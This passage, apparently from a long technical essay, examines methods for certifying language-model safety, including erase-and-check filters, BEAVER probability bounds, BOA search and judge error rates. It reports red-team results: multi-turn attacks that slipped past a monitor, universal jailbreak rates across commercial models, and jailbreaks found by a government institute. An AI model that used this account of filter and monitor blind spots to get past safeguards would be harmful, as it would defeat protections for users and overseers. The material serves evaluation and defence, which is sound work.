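Erase-and-check is the more useful of the two approaches for a worst-case claim because its guarantee concerns actual prompts. It can also extend the result of an enumeration to longer prompts. Suppose all the requests in the earlier family of 120,000 template prompts are harmful, and an evaluator runs a deterministic filter on every prompt. If the filter flags them all, erase-and-check with $d = 20$ will provably block each one followed by any 20 tokens, subject to the condition about token boundaries. This guarantee holds for a language model of any size or design.

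If the filter missed even one prompt in the family, the claim would fail for that prompt, with or without additions. Llama 2 missed 8% of the AdvBench requests without any attack. A rewording counts as a new request, so the evaluator has to include it in the family and check it separately. The certificate can't show that the list of rewordings is complete.

A filter, like re-encoding, can't protect an open model from the person running it, who can simply leave the filter out. A certificate for the model itself would still hold, provided nobody changed the weights.

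Even with the filter in place, the harm may not be visible in any single prompt. Pratap and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a request over four innocent-looking messages, and 42% of these conversations ended in a jailbreak. A monitor that reread the whole conversation after each message flagged only 12% of the successful attacks.

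## Can all of a model's likely responses to one prompt be checked?

A safety claim about the model itself, rather than the filter around it, requires a bound on the model's output. Bounds that cover a family of prompts become too loose to be useful after a few layers. An evaluator can instead take one prompt and search the possible responses to it, which has worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

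### Why responses are easier to search than prompts

The probability that a model answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$\mu(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

A response's probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. None of these factors exceeds 1, so adding a token never raises the probability. The responses that start with a given opening have a total probability equal to the opening's. The search can therefore skip an opening with probability 0.001 and all its continuations, which adds at most 0.001 to the error in the estimated chance of harm. A partial prompt or partial tokenization gives no such limit on the attack score.

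Fewer than 1,000 openings of a given length can each have a probability above 0.001, because a response has only one opening of that length and so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Across all lengths up to 32 tokens, fewer than 32,000 openings can be that likely, whatever the size of the vocabulary. By comparison, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁶³ texts of 32 tokens.

The search can't prove that a harmful response is impossible. Softmax gives every next token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution can produce any text. It is more useful to find the total probability of the harmful responses.

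### How BEAVER bounds the chance of harm

BEAVER, a verifier that Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, introduced and revised in 2026, answers this question with a lower and an upper bound. It stores the responses it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which every node is an opening and every branch adds one token. The leaves of the tree form the frontier. Some are complete responses that the judge has already classified, and the rest are unresolved. Here is a frontier with made-up numbers:

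| Leaf | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A short refusal | 0.40 | Safe |
| A longer refusal | 0.15 | Safe |
| A harmful answer | 0.08 | Harmful |
| "Sure, here" | 0.20 | Unresolved |
| "I would" | 0.10 | Unresolved |
| All other openings | 0.07 | Unresolved |

The safe responses have a total probability of 0.55, the harmful one has 0.08, and the unresolved openings have the remaining 0.37. The chance of harm is therefore between 0.08, if every unresolved opening leads to a safe response, and 0.45, if every one leads to a harmful response. Wadhwa and colleagues instead bound the chance of a compliant (here, safe) response, which is between 0.55 and 0.92 in this example.

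BEAVER narrows the bounds by repeating three steps:

1. Take the most probable unresolved leaf.
2. If it is a complete response, let the judge classify it. This needs no forward pass.
3. Otherwise, run the model once on the opening and add a new leaf for each possible next token.

In the example, BEAVER would next run the model on "Sure, here". This divides the 0.20 among the continuations but doesn't change the bounds, because only a verdict on a response changes them. The search stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used its budget of forward passes. The evaluator can also stop it at any time, because the bounds are valid after every step.

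To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most 500 next tokens per opening and 10,000 unresolved leaves. It counts the probability of everything it drops as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound. On the two harder tasks in the experiments, the dropped probability was about 0.02 per prompt.

The judge can sometimes decide before a response is complete. In a worked example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model suggests a command for listing files, and the judge rejects any command containing certain forbidden words. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search takes eight forward passes and bounds the chance of a violation between 0.09 and 0.42. If the judge rejects a command as soon as a forbidden word appears, the search needs only five passes, and the lower bound rises to 0.17. This shortcut is sound only if later text cannot undo the violation.

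### What the optimality theorem covers

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer forward passes than BEAVER. Any verifier must run the model on every unfinished opening whose probability is above the tolerance, because that opening would otherwise stay unresolved. Any beginning of such an opening is at least as probable as the opening itself, so it is above the tolerance too. BEAVER always takes the most probable leaf next, so it runs the model on all of these openings before any others, and then it stops.

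The theorem is about the most probable unresolved leaf, not the total probability of all unresolved leaves. In the example with the file command, no unresolved leaf was above 0.08, but their total was 0.33. Choosing the most probable leaf may not be the quickest way to reduce this total. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.40 and thousands of possible next tokens, while another has a probability of 0.30 and almost certainly ends at the next token. Running the model on the second would let the judge settle nearly 0.30 at once, but BEAVER starts with the first.

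### Results on three tasks

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts, made by placing an adversarial system message before an ordinary test request:

| Task | A response violates the rule if | Longest response | Budget in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | It contains an email address from a leaked collection | 16 tokens | 500 |
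| Secure code | A code scanner finds an insecure pattern | 32 tokens | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | A classifier rates any opening of it as toxic | 32 tokens | 2,500 |

They called a prompt "safe" if at least 90% of the probability provably went to compliant responses, and "risky" if less than 90% provably did. Prompts whose bounds lay on both sides of 90% stayed open. These are the results for toxicity, with the number that a sampling method left open for comparison:

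| Model | Risky | Safe | Open | Open with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 266 |

"Safe" here means that violations are fairly uncommon, but they can still occur. A prompt with a 10% chance of a toxic response can count as safe, yet someone who sent it 22 times would have a 90% chance of getting at least one toxic response.

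Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks, with 32 prompts running at once on one graphics processor (two for the largest model). On the toxicity task, the classifier accounted for 73% of that time. Privacy prompts took only 3.5 seconds, because usually only a few addresses were likely responses.

The sampling method drew random responses and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds were sound too. But it often drew responses it already had, and it ran a forward pass for every token each time. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On secure code, it identified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling took 13 times as many passes.

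The comparison shows how much computation certainty requires, but it understates the efficiency of ordinary sampling, which aims only for high confidence. For Gemma-3-12B, toxic responses had on average between 68% and 97% of the probability. If a prompt's chance of a toxic response were 10% or less, five samples would include four toxic responses less than once in 2,000 attempts. Five samples take at most 160 forward passes, while BEAVER used 595 on average. An evaluator who can accept a small risk of error could often recognize a prompt that is likely to produce toxic responses sooner by sampling.

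### How far the bounds can tighten

Lowering the tolerance narrows the bounds, but slowly. Wadhwa and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-4B:

| Tolerance | Code: unresolved | Code: passes | Toxicity: unresolved | Toxicity: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

To prove that a prompt produces a violation less than once in 10,000 responses, the evaluator must get the unresolved probability below 0.0001. On the code task, each tenfold reduction in tolerance removed about 38% of the unresolved probability and took five times as many passes. If that trend continued, the average prompt would need about 15 further reductions and more than 10¹⁰ times as many passes. Some prompts are much easier than the average, but for most of them this method can't currently establish that harm is rare.

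A well-behaved model can be hard to certify because it can word a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance. Much of the probability then stays unresolved even if every wording is harmless. Merging these wordings in a decision diagram would help, but attention prevents this for responses, as it does for prompts.

### Searching for a single harmful response

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask whether any single harmful response is more probable than a threshold. Any particular long response is very improbable, so the threshold depends on length. In the main tests, the threshold was one ten-thousandth of the average probability of an opening with the same number of tokens.

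Proving that no response above the probability threshold is harmful does not limit the total chance of harm. If 100,000 harmful responses each had a probability of one in a million, all of them could fall below the threshold, but the model would still give one of them 10% of the time.

The team's program, BOA, had ten minutes for each of 128 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which it found a qualifying harmful response, compared with random sampling that processed the same number of tokens:

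| Model | Sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 7.8% |

BOA did better on all eight models, but by five requests or fewer on six of them. The clearest improvement was on the smaller Llama 3.1 model, from 15 requests to 31.

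Many searches ended without an answer. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, BOA ran out of time on 89 of the 128 requests (70%), found a harmful response for 31 and exhausted the search on only eight. For the larger model, it ran out of time on 53 requests (41%), found a harmful response for 17 and exhausted the search on 58. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the search trees. The smaller model had an average of 2.33 candidate tokens per step, and its refusals were about 23 tokens long, which would make roughly 280 million paths. The larger model had 1.77 candidates per step and refusals of about 12 tokens, which would make fewer than 1,000.

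### What "Unsat" proves

BOA's negative answer is "Unsat" (unsatisfiable), which Lin and colleagues explain inconsistently. Their introduction says it means that no qualifying harmful response exists. The formal definition requires only evidence of sufficient exploration, and the paper adds that the answer does not rule out such a response globally. The results section again treats an exhausted search as a guarantee that no such response exists within the likelihood limit. The discussion calls BOA a tool for falsification, not a formal verifier.

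The last description fits the program best. An exhausted search would prove that no qualifying response exists if BOA discarded only openings that can't lead to one, but BOA can discard others in two ways.

The search looks at no more than the 512 most probable tokens at each step. Many sampling rules let a model choose from the smallest set of tokens that together reach a certain probability, such as 90%. Lin and colleagues note that this set usually has fewer than 512 members. That is a reasonable basis for a fast search but not for a proof, because the set may sometimes be larger. The limit could matter for Vicuna and the Llama models, but not for the Gemma and Qwen models, whose sampling rules in these tests never allowed more than 64 tokens. BEAVER also drops improbable tokens, but it adds their probability to the unresolved total.

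The other problem is that BOA discards an opening when its probability is below the threshold for its length, although the definition applies the threshold only to the full response. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁵ for five tokens and 10⁻¹² for 50. A harmful 50-token response might start with five tokens whose joint probability is 10⁻⁶, then continue so predictably that the whole response has a probability of 10⁻⁷. The response qualifies, but BOA drops it after the fifth token. Comparing every opening with the lowest threshold for any permitted length would fix this, but it would make the search much larger.

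The answer also depends on the rule for sampling tokens. When Lin and colleagues switched the smaller Llama 3.1 model to another common rule, BOA found harmful responses for more than 90% of the requests instead of 24%. A guarantee for one rule therefore may not hold for another.

### Bounds from one side

Even when harm is very rare, an evaluator may be able to prove that its probability is above some small value. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. Because the responses are all different and their probabilities are known, the sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search is. The method assumes that if any opening of a response is harmful, the response remains harmful however it continues. This is always true if the judge looks for forbidden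 words, but it can fail if the judge considers the text as a whole.

In tests with responses of up to 128 tokens, random sampling found no harmful response, so its lower bound on the chance of harm was zero. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search usually gave a positive bound, but never more than about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula for estimating the range of a probability from samples at a chosen confidence level. In one case, the chance of harm was certainly above 1.3 in a million and, with 95% confidence, below 10%, a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

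A tiny lower bound on the probability of a harmful response is weak evidence against a model, because softmax gives every text a nonzero probability. The method becomes informative when the bound is large enough to matter at the scale of real use. If the probability were one in a million, a service that answered the same prompt ten million times would produce about ten harmful responses.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and ran it on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, with the same budget as BEAVER. It proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did in every case, for example 20 against 47 for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. The test favoured BEAVER, since "risky" meant a chance of violation above 10% and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events. Other methods estimate the probability of rare harms without bounding it. The method in *Estimating Tail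 Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) can guide deployment decisions, but its estimates may be too low.

### Bounded continuation trees

Another option is to build a small tree of likely continuations and measure how much of its probability leads to harm. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) do this in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, using a kind of tree that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) introduced in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. At each step they keep the fewest tokens that together have 99% of the probability, but never more than two. They stop after eight tokens, so the tree has at most 256 complete paths.

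If two tokens are always enough to reach 99%, the tree covers at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the probability. If the two most probable tokens together have only 70% at every step, it covers 0.7⁸, or about 6%. Kapoor and colleagues assign the remaining probability to an "unknown" state. They could have added that probability to the harmful probability to get an upper bound, but they don't report one.

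One study tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most probable token, none of them gave a harmful response, so checking only that response to each request would have made all four look equally safe. But the trees of likely responses had a harmful probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.002 to 0.004 for the other three.

Eight tokens are about six words, so the judge has to predict how the response will continue. The harmful probability in the tree is therefore not a sound lower bound for complete responses, but it does seem useful for ranking prompts. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full responses to each of 540 prompts per model, had a different classifier judge them, and found rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 with the tree's results.

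In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) count the discarded probability to get sound upper and lower bounds. They test this mainly on a very small model with a 53-token vocabulary, which plans the steps for manufacturing a part. One version answered every test case correctly when it always chose the most probable token, but it still gave more than 9% of its probability to other plans. Spieker and colleagues also warn that violations may be among the discarded paths, so finding none in the remaining paths does not prove that there are none.

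Of the four methods tested on full-size chat models, only BEAVER reports sound bounds on both sides:

| Method | What it measures | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | Total chance of a violation | Sound | Sound |
| BOA | Whether one harmful response is likely enough | Proof if it finds one | No proof |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Total chance of harm | Sound | Statistical |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Chance of an opening that looks harmful | Depends on the judge's guess | Not reported |

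### Long responses

BEAVER limits responses to 32 tokens, or about two sentences, while a harmful answer may run to several hundred words. It treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so one that became toxic at the fortieth token would pass the check. The limit suits the privacy task, because none of the leaked addresses is longer than 16 tokens, and the code task, because the insecure line nearly always comes first. For an ordinary harmful request, 32 tokens would show little more than whether the model starts to comply.

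*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, which can be used to estimate how quickly the search becomes harder as responses get longer. With a branching factor of $b$, a typical response of $n$ tokens has a probability of about $b^{-n}$. If $b$ is only 1.2, that probability falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 38 tokens and is about 10⁻⁴⁰ at 500 tokens. A search with any practical tolerance would therefore stop before reaching the end of a typical 500-token response.

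Safety training may make the search somewhat easier. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the further training that chat models receive sharply concentrates the probability at the start of the response, so there are fewer likely openings to check. But even with a small branching factor, the number of likely responses grows exponentially over hundreds of tokens.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often don't see it. If $c$ is the chain, the chance of a harmful answer is

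$$\Pr[\text{harm}] = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, \Pr[\text{harm} \mid x, c].$$

An exact search would have to cover the likely chains of thought as well as the likely answers. A chain can have thousands of tokens, so practically every chain has a probability far below any usable tolerance.

Wadhwa and colleagues avoided this by sampling. They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from two reasoning models and used BEAVER to bound only the answer that follows each chain. The bounds are certain for each sampled chain, but they give only a statistical estimate for the prompt as a whole. With one of the models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were provably risky after some chains and provably safe after others.

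Reading the chain was not a reliable substitute for checking the answer. On the code task, 22% of the chains with an acceptable draft led to a risky answer in one model and 49% in the other. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the answer did not contradict it. Chains that contained a decision to refuse a toxic request rarely led to a risky answer, but few of those answers were provably safe. For the second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, only one of 301 was, because the refusals had too many possible wordings.

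### Access to token probabilities

BEAVER needs the probability of every possible next token. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can compute them for a model with public weights, but most outsiders who test a commercial model see only its text. If a provider also gave the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, an evaluator could compute sound but looser bounds by treating all other tokens as unresolved.

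The search also has to use the deployed system's probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues verified the models' unmodified distributions, but many services sharpen the distribution or exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Either change alters the probability of every response, so the evaluator would have to repeat the search with the service's settings.

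## Can a bound support the claim that no attack exists in a family?

A bound applies to a score, a set of prompts and a model that an evaluator has specified. People who rely on it usually want to know whether anyone can get harmful answers from a chatbot in use. Suppose the evaluator has proved that

$$\max_{x \in X} f(x) \le U < \tau.$$

Then no prompt in the family $X$ reaches the threshold $\tau$. To conclude that the deployed system has no attack in $X$, the evaluator needs six premises:

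1. The family is stated exactly.
2. Any harmful reply would score at least $\tau$, however it begins.
3. The judge recognizes every harmful reply.
4. Users get the same model, system prompt, sampling settings and filters that the evaluator tested.
5. The proof allows for rounding in the deployed computation.
6. The search finished, or it stopped with every remaining part of the family below $\tau$.

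### The family, the score and the judge

A file with 50 framings, 200 requests and 12 languages defines a family in this sense if it also contains every translation and specifies how to combine the parts. "Role-play jailbreaks" is not such a family, because nobody can say exactly which prompts belong to it.

To support the claim that no attack exists, the score must flag every harmful reply. If it also flags harmless replies, the proof becomes harder but not wrong. A score that misses harmful replies, such as the probability of an agreeable opening, can make the conclusion false.

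Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) treat harmlessness as a yes-or-no test and note that users, developers and regulators may disagree about it. Anthropic has proposed a way to rate jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5, and points out that no agreed framework exists for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

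A judge can flag failed attacks or miss successful ones, but only misses can lead an evaluator to conclude wrongly that a family contains no attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If a family contained exactly one attack, a judge with that miss rate would miss it about a quarter of the time, even if the evaluator had run every prompt.

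*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results, mostly in the other direction. Of 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, people confirmed only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. The selection was unusually hard because the first judge had flagged every response in it. These results also don't measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed, because people labelled only those it had flagged.

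A robustness certificate can hold when the classifier's answer is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate guarantees only that a classifier's output stays the same within some region. A classifier that always gives the same answer would be certified everywhere. If a safety filter wrongly allows a harmful prompt, a certificate may prove that it also allows every similar one. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to drop other protections.

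### From the tested system to the deployed one

Deployed systems change often. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request the institute tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from checking how well the final setup worked.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system in which the developer retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A proof that depends on the weights would be out of date within a day. An evaluator could still rerun the 120,000 template prompts on each version, which would take about seven hours at the speed assumed earlier, plus the judge's time.

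Even with identical weights, the deployed program doesn't compute exactly what the mathematics describes. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In double precision, a standard number format, starting with 2⁵³, adding 1 and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from run to run. Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of softsign, a function in some networks that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

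In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what these networks computed when deployed. They designed the networks to deceive, so the result doesn't imply that rounding changes much in an ordinary model. The result matters most when the evaluator doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights.

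For an ordinary model, the evaluator can increase $U$ by a proven allowance for rounding error, although Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed computation is significantly harder than bounding the ideal one. Running every prompt on the deployed system avoids this problem, but the result covers only those runs.

An unfinished search leaves some prompts without a verdict, and the evaluator should report them separately instead of counting them as safe.

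### A defensible claim and an overclaim

Suppose an evaluator has run the whole template family. With made-up results, a defensible claim might read:

> On 1 December 2026, the evaluator ran each of the 120,000 prompts in file T once on model M, with system prompt S and filter F. M always chose the most probable next token and could write up to 200 tokens. Every run finished. Judge J, which rates harm from 0 to 1, gave no response a score above 0.62, which is below the threshold of 0.80 that the evaluator had set in advance. In a separate test, J missed 5% of the responses that people had labelled harmful. This result does not cover other prompts, sampled or longer responses, conversations of several turns, or later versions of M, S or F.

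The same evidence does not support the claim "Model M is provably immune to template jailbreaks in 12 languages." This claim extends the result from one file to every template anyone might write. It also omits the system prompt and the filter, which may have prevented most of the harmful responses. "Immune" suggests that the model would never give a harmful answer, but the evaluator saw only one response to each prompt. "Provably" is inaccurate because the judge has a 5% miss rate.

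The longer version is also easier to refute. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that one counterexample disproves a certified claim but not a claim about an average success rate, which already allows for individual failures. Anyone with access to the same system could disprove the evaluator's claim by finding one prompt in file T whose response scores 0.80 or more.

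If the deployed model samples its responses, the evaluator needs to bound the chance of harm for each prompt. At BEAVER's reported speed, 120,000 prompts would take about a week on one GPU, and the bounds would cover only 32-token responses.

### What a random sample can show

When a family is too large to enumerate, an evaluator can test random members. If a share $p$ of the family is attacks, the chance that $n$ independent draws contain none is $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 draws, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. An evaluator who finds no attacks in 3,000 draws can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of the family.

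Under the 0.1% limit, the template family could still contain up to 120 attacks. The earlier family of 20 words with five options each has 9.5 × 10¹³ texts and could contain up to about 10¹¹ attacks. To bring the limit below one attack, the evaluator would need about three times as many draws as there are texts. These figures assume that the judge never misses an attack. If it missed 23.6% of attacks at random, the 0.1% limit would rise to 0.13%.

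Timm and colleagues tested part of a large family in this way. They combined 67 simple jailbreak techniques into more than 10⁸ variants and drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more from the same techniques. They called a variant universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants |
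|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding no universal variant in 1,000 random draws limits their share to about 0.3%, so roughly 300,000 of the 10⁸ variants could still be universal. This figure is approximate because the draws gave equal weight to each of the 23 main techniques rather than to each variant. The test is also less sensitive because the judge misses some successful attacks. At the judge's average error rates, a variant would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the judge to count 75%.

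In the rows for Grok and Gemini, the success rate depends heavily on how the evaluator chooses the variants. For Gemini, variants chosen by the expert were universal about 26 times as often as those chosen at random. A low rate in a random sample is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled attacker would find in the same family.

### BEAVER's certificates for a distribution of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues combine sampling with exact bounds. They drew BEAVER's 300 test prompts for each task at random from larger sets of 10,000 prompts for privacy, 4,096 for secure code and 5,000 for toxicity. They generated the adversarial system messages in these sets by inserting random instructions into role descriptions.

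From the number of sampled prompts that BEAVER proved risky (a chance of violation above 10%), they estimated the share of the whole set that it would prove risky, using a Clopper–Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, the lower end is the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the share at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. These are the intervals:

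| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45–57% | 29–40% | 14–23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43–54% | 33–45% | 90–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48–60% | 34–46% | 83–91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47–58% | 27–38% | 26–37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45–56% | 46–57% | 90–96% |

The privacy intervals all overlap, so Wadhwa and colleagues do not claim that any model leaks less than another. On toxicity, the two Qwen3 models are clearly better than the other three.

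These certificates are good evidence of risk but weak evidence of safety, because they count prompts that BEAVER left undecided as not risky. Only the lower end of each interval therefore also applies to the true share of risky prompts. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, BEAVER left 104 of the 300 prompts undecided. If all of these were risky, the upper limit would be about 58%, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 58%.

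Sampling wasn't necessary here, because at the speed Wadhwa and colleagues report, BEAVER could have checked all 5,000 toxicity prompts in about seven hours. That would have given a list and an exact count of the prompts it can prove risky. Sampling becomes necessary for much larger sets.

### Why an average is not a worst case

An average gives every prompt a fixed weight, but an attacker can send the worst one every time.

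An average over ordinary traffic predicts what ordinary users will see, but it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get. Before releasing GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI took recent user conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply and estimated how often it produced disallowed content.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, put the difference in a formula. Suppose attackers account for a share $\alpha$ of all uses, get a forbidden output past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and cause a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time. The expected loss per use is then at least

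$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda,$$

however low the filter's average error is. If attackers make one in 100,000 of ten million requests and succeed half the time, about 50 harmful outputs get through.

Jung and Szyller demonstrated a related gap on image classifiers. They gave 1% of the training images wrong labels, choosing images that seemed easy to attack. In one network trained to resist attacks, small changes caused misclassification of 37% of the ordinary images it had classified correctly. Changes of the same size restored the original label for 91% of the relabelled images whose wrong label it had learned. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because a mislabelled image still looks like its true class. But the network's accuracy under standard attacks hardly changed, so the usual test would not have revealed these weak points.

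### Attackers who leave the family

The main objection to a certificate for a family is that attackers don't have to stay in it. They can reword a request, switch to a language the family doesn't include, or spread the request over several messages.

Experience with current models supports this objection, since other people have jailbroken both models that withstood Timm and colleagues' variants. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to multi-turn agent tasks within days. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Either jailbreak may have been among the variants that nobody tested. It may also have used methods outside the family,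 which excludes any attack that adapts to the target's responses.

Results for one subject don't carry over to others either. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a red-teamer reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological requests but much less time for other harmful categories.

Security proofs in cryptography also depend on assumptions about the attacker, but these are much broader than the assumptions behind a certificate for $X$, which covers only a list of prompts. Villa and colleagues explain that a cryptographic proof covers every strategy open to an attacker with limited computing power.

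A provider can fully answer the objection by making the system accept only prompts in the family. Suppose a customer-service tool lets users choose a product, a problem and a language from menus, then builds the prompt itself and starts a new conversation each time. Users can't reword anything or spread a request over several turns. Re-encoding the text likewise prevents them from choosing its tokenization. But adding one free-text field of 20 tokens would allow about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts, and most chatbots are useful because people can type whatever they like.

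For an ordinary chatbot, a more realistic use is regression testing, or checking that old faults have not returned. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak that red-teamers find into templates for later tests. A developer could run the whole template family on every new version. The tests also need to cover every subject. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks from the expert set fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four subjects.

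A fixed family is also useful for comparing defences, because every defence faces the same prompts. The comparison is fair only if the judge makes similar errors on each system. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies with the model and the attack, and that some attacks seem successful mainly because they produce responses that the judge wrongly labels harmful. Developers may also tune a defence to a published family, which would improve its score on that family more than its general security.

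### What the undecidability theorem rules out

Amer and colleagues study "guards", programs that read each output of a language model and either block or pass it. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Assuming that the model can produce any finite string, they prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every string whether the policy forbids it.

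If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given string, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To decide whether the policy forbids a given string, a program can search for a prompt that makes the model produce that string, then check whether the guard blocks that prompt. The search always ends because the model can produce every string, so this program is an algorithm for the policy.

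Some natural policies are undecidable, such as one that forbids exactly those programs that would ever delete a user's files. Given any program P, we can write a second program that runs P in isolation and deletes the files if P stops. A guard that enforced this policy exactly would block the second program if and only if P stops. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

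For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, and the policy would be decidable. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Real systems limit the length of their outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. With a length limit, only finitely many outputs are possible, and a list of the forbidden ones is an exact guard. For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the correct list for every length limit, but this doesn't rule out finding the list for a particular system. In the template example, the evaluator has 120,000 responses to classify, which would take one person 2,000 hours at a minute each, or about a year of full-time work.

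The theorem is also consistent with filters that rarely make mistakes. Amer and colleagues show that for any distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted outputs no more often than that rate. The guard blocks everything except the permitted members of a finite set that contains nearly all the probability. A monitor that watches a program run can be exact if it can stop specified actions, such as deleting a file, before they happen.

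The theorem does limit what "the judge is right" can mean. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure, so every evaluation has to use some decidable test instead. BEAVER's bounds are sound for that test, but human reviewers have to assess whether the test matches what people mean by "secure".

### How published safety claims are worded

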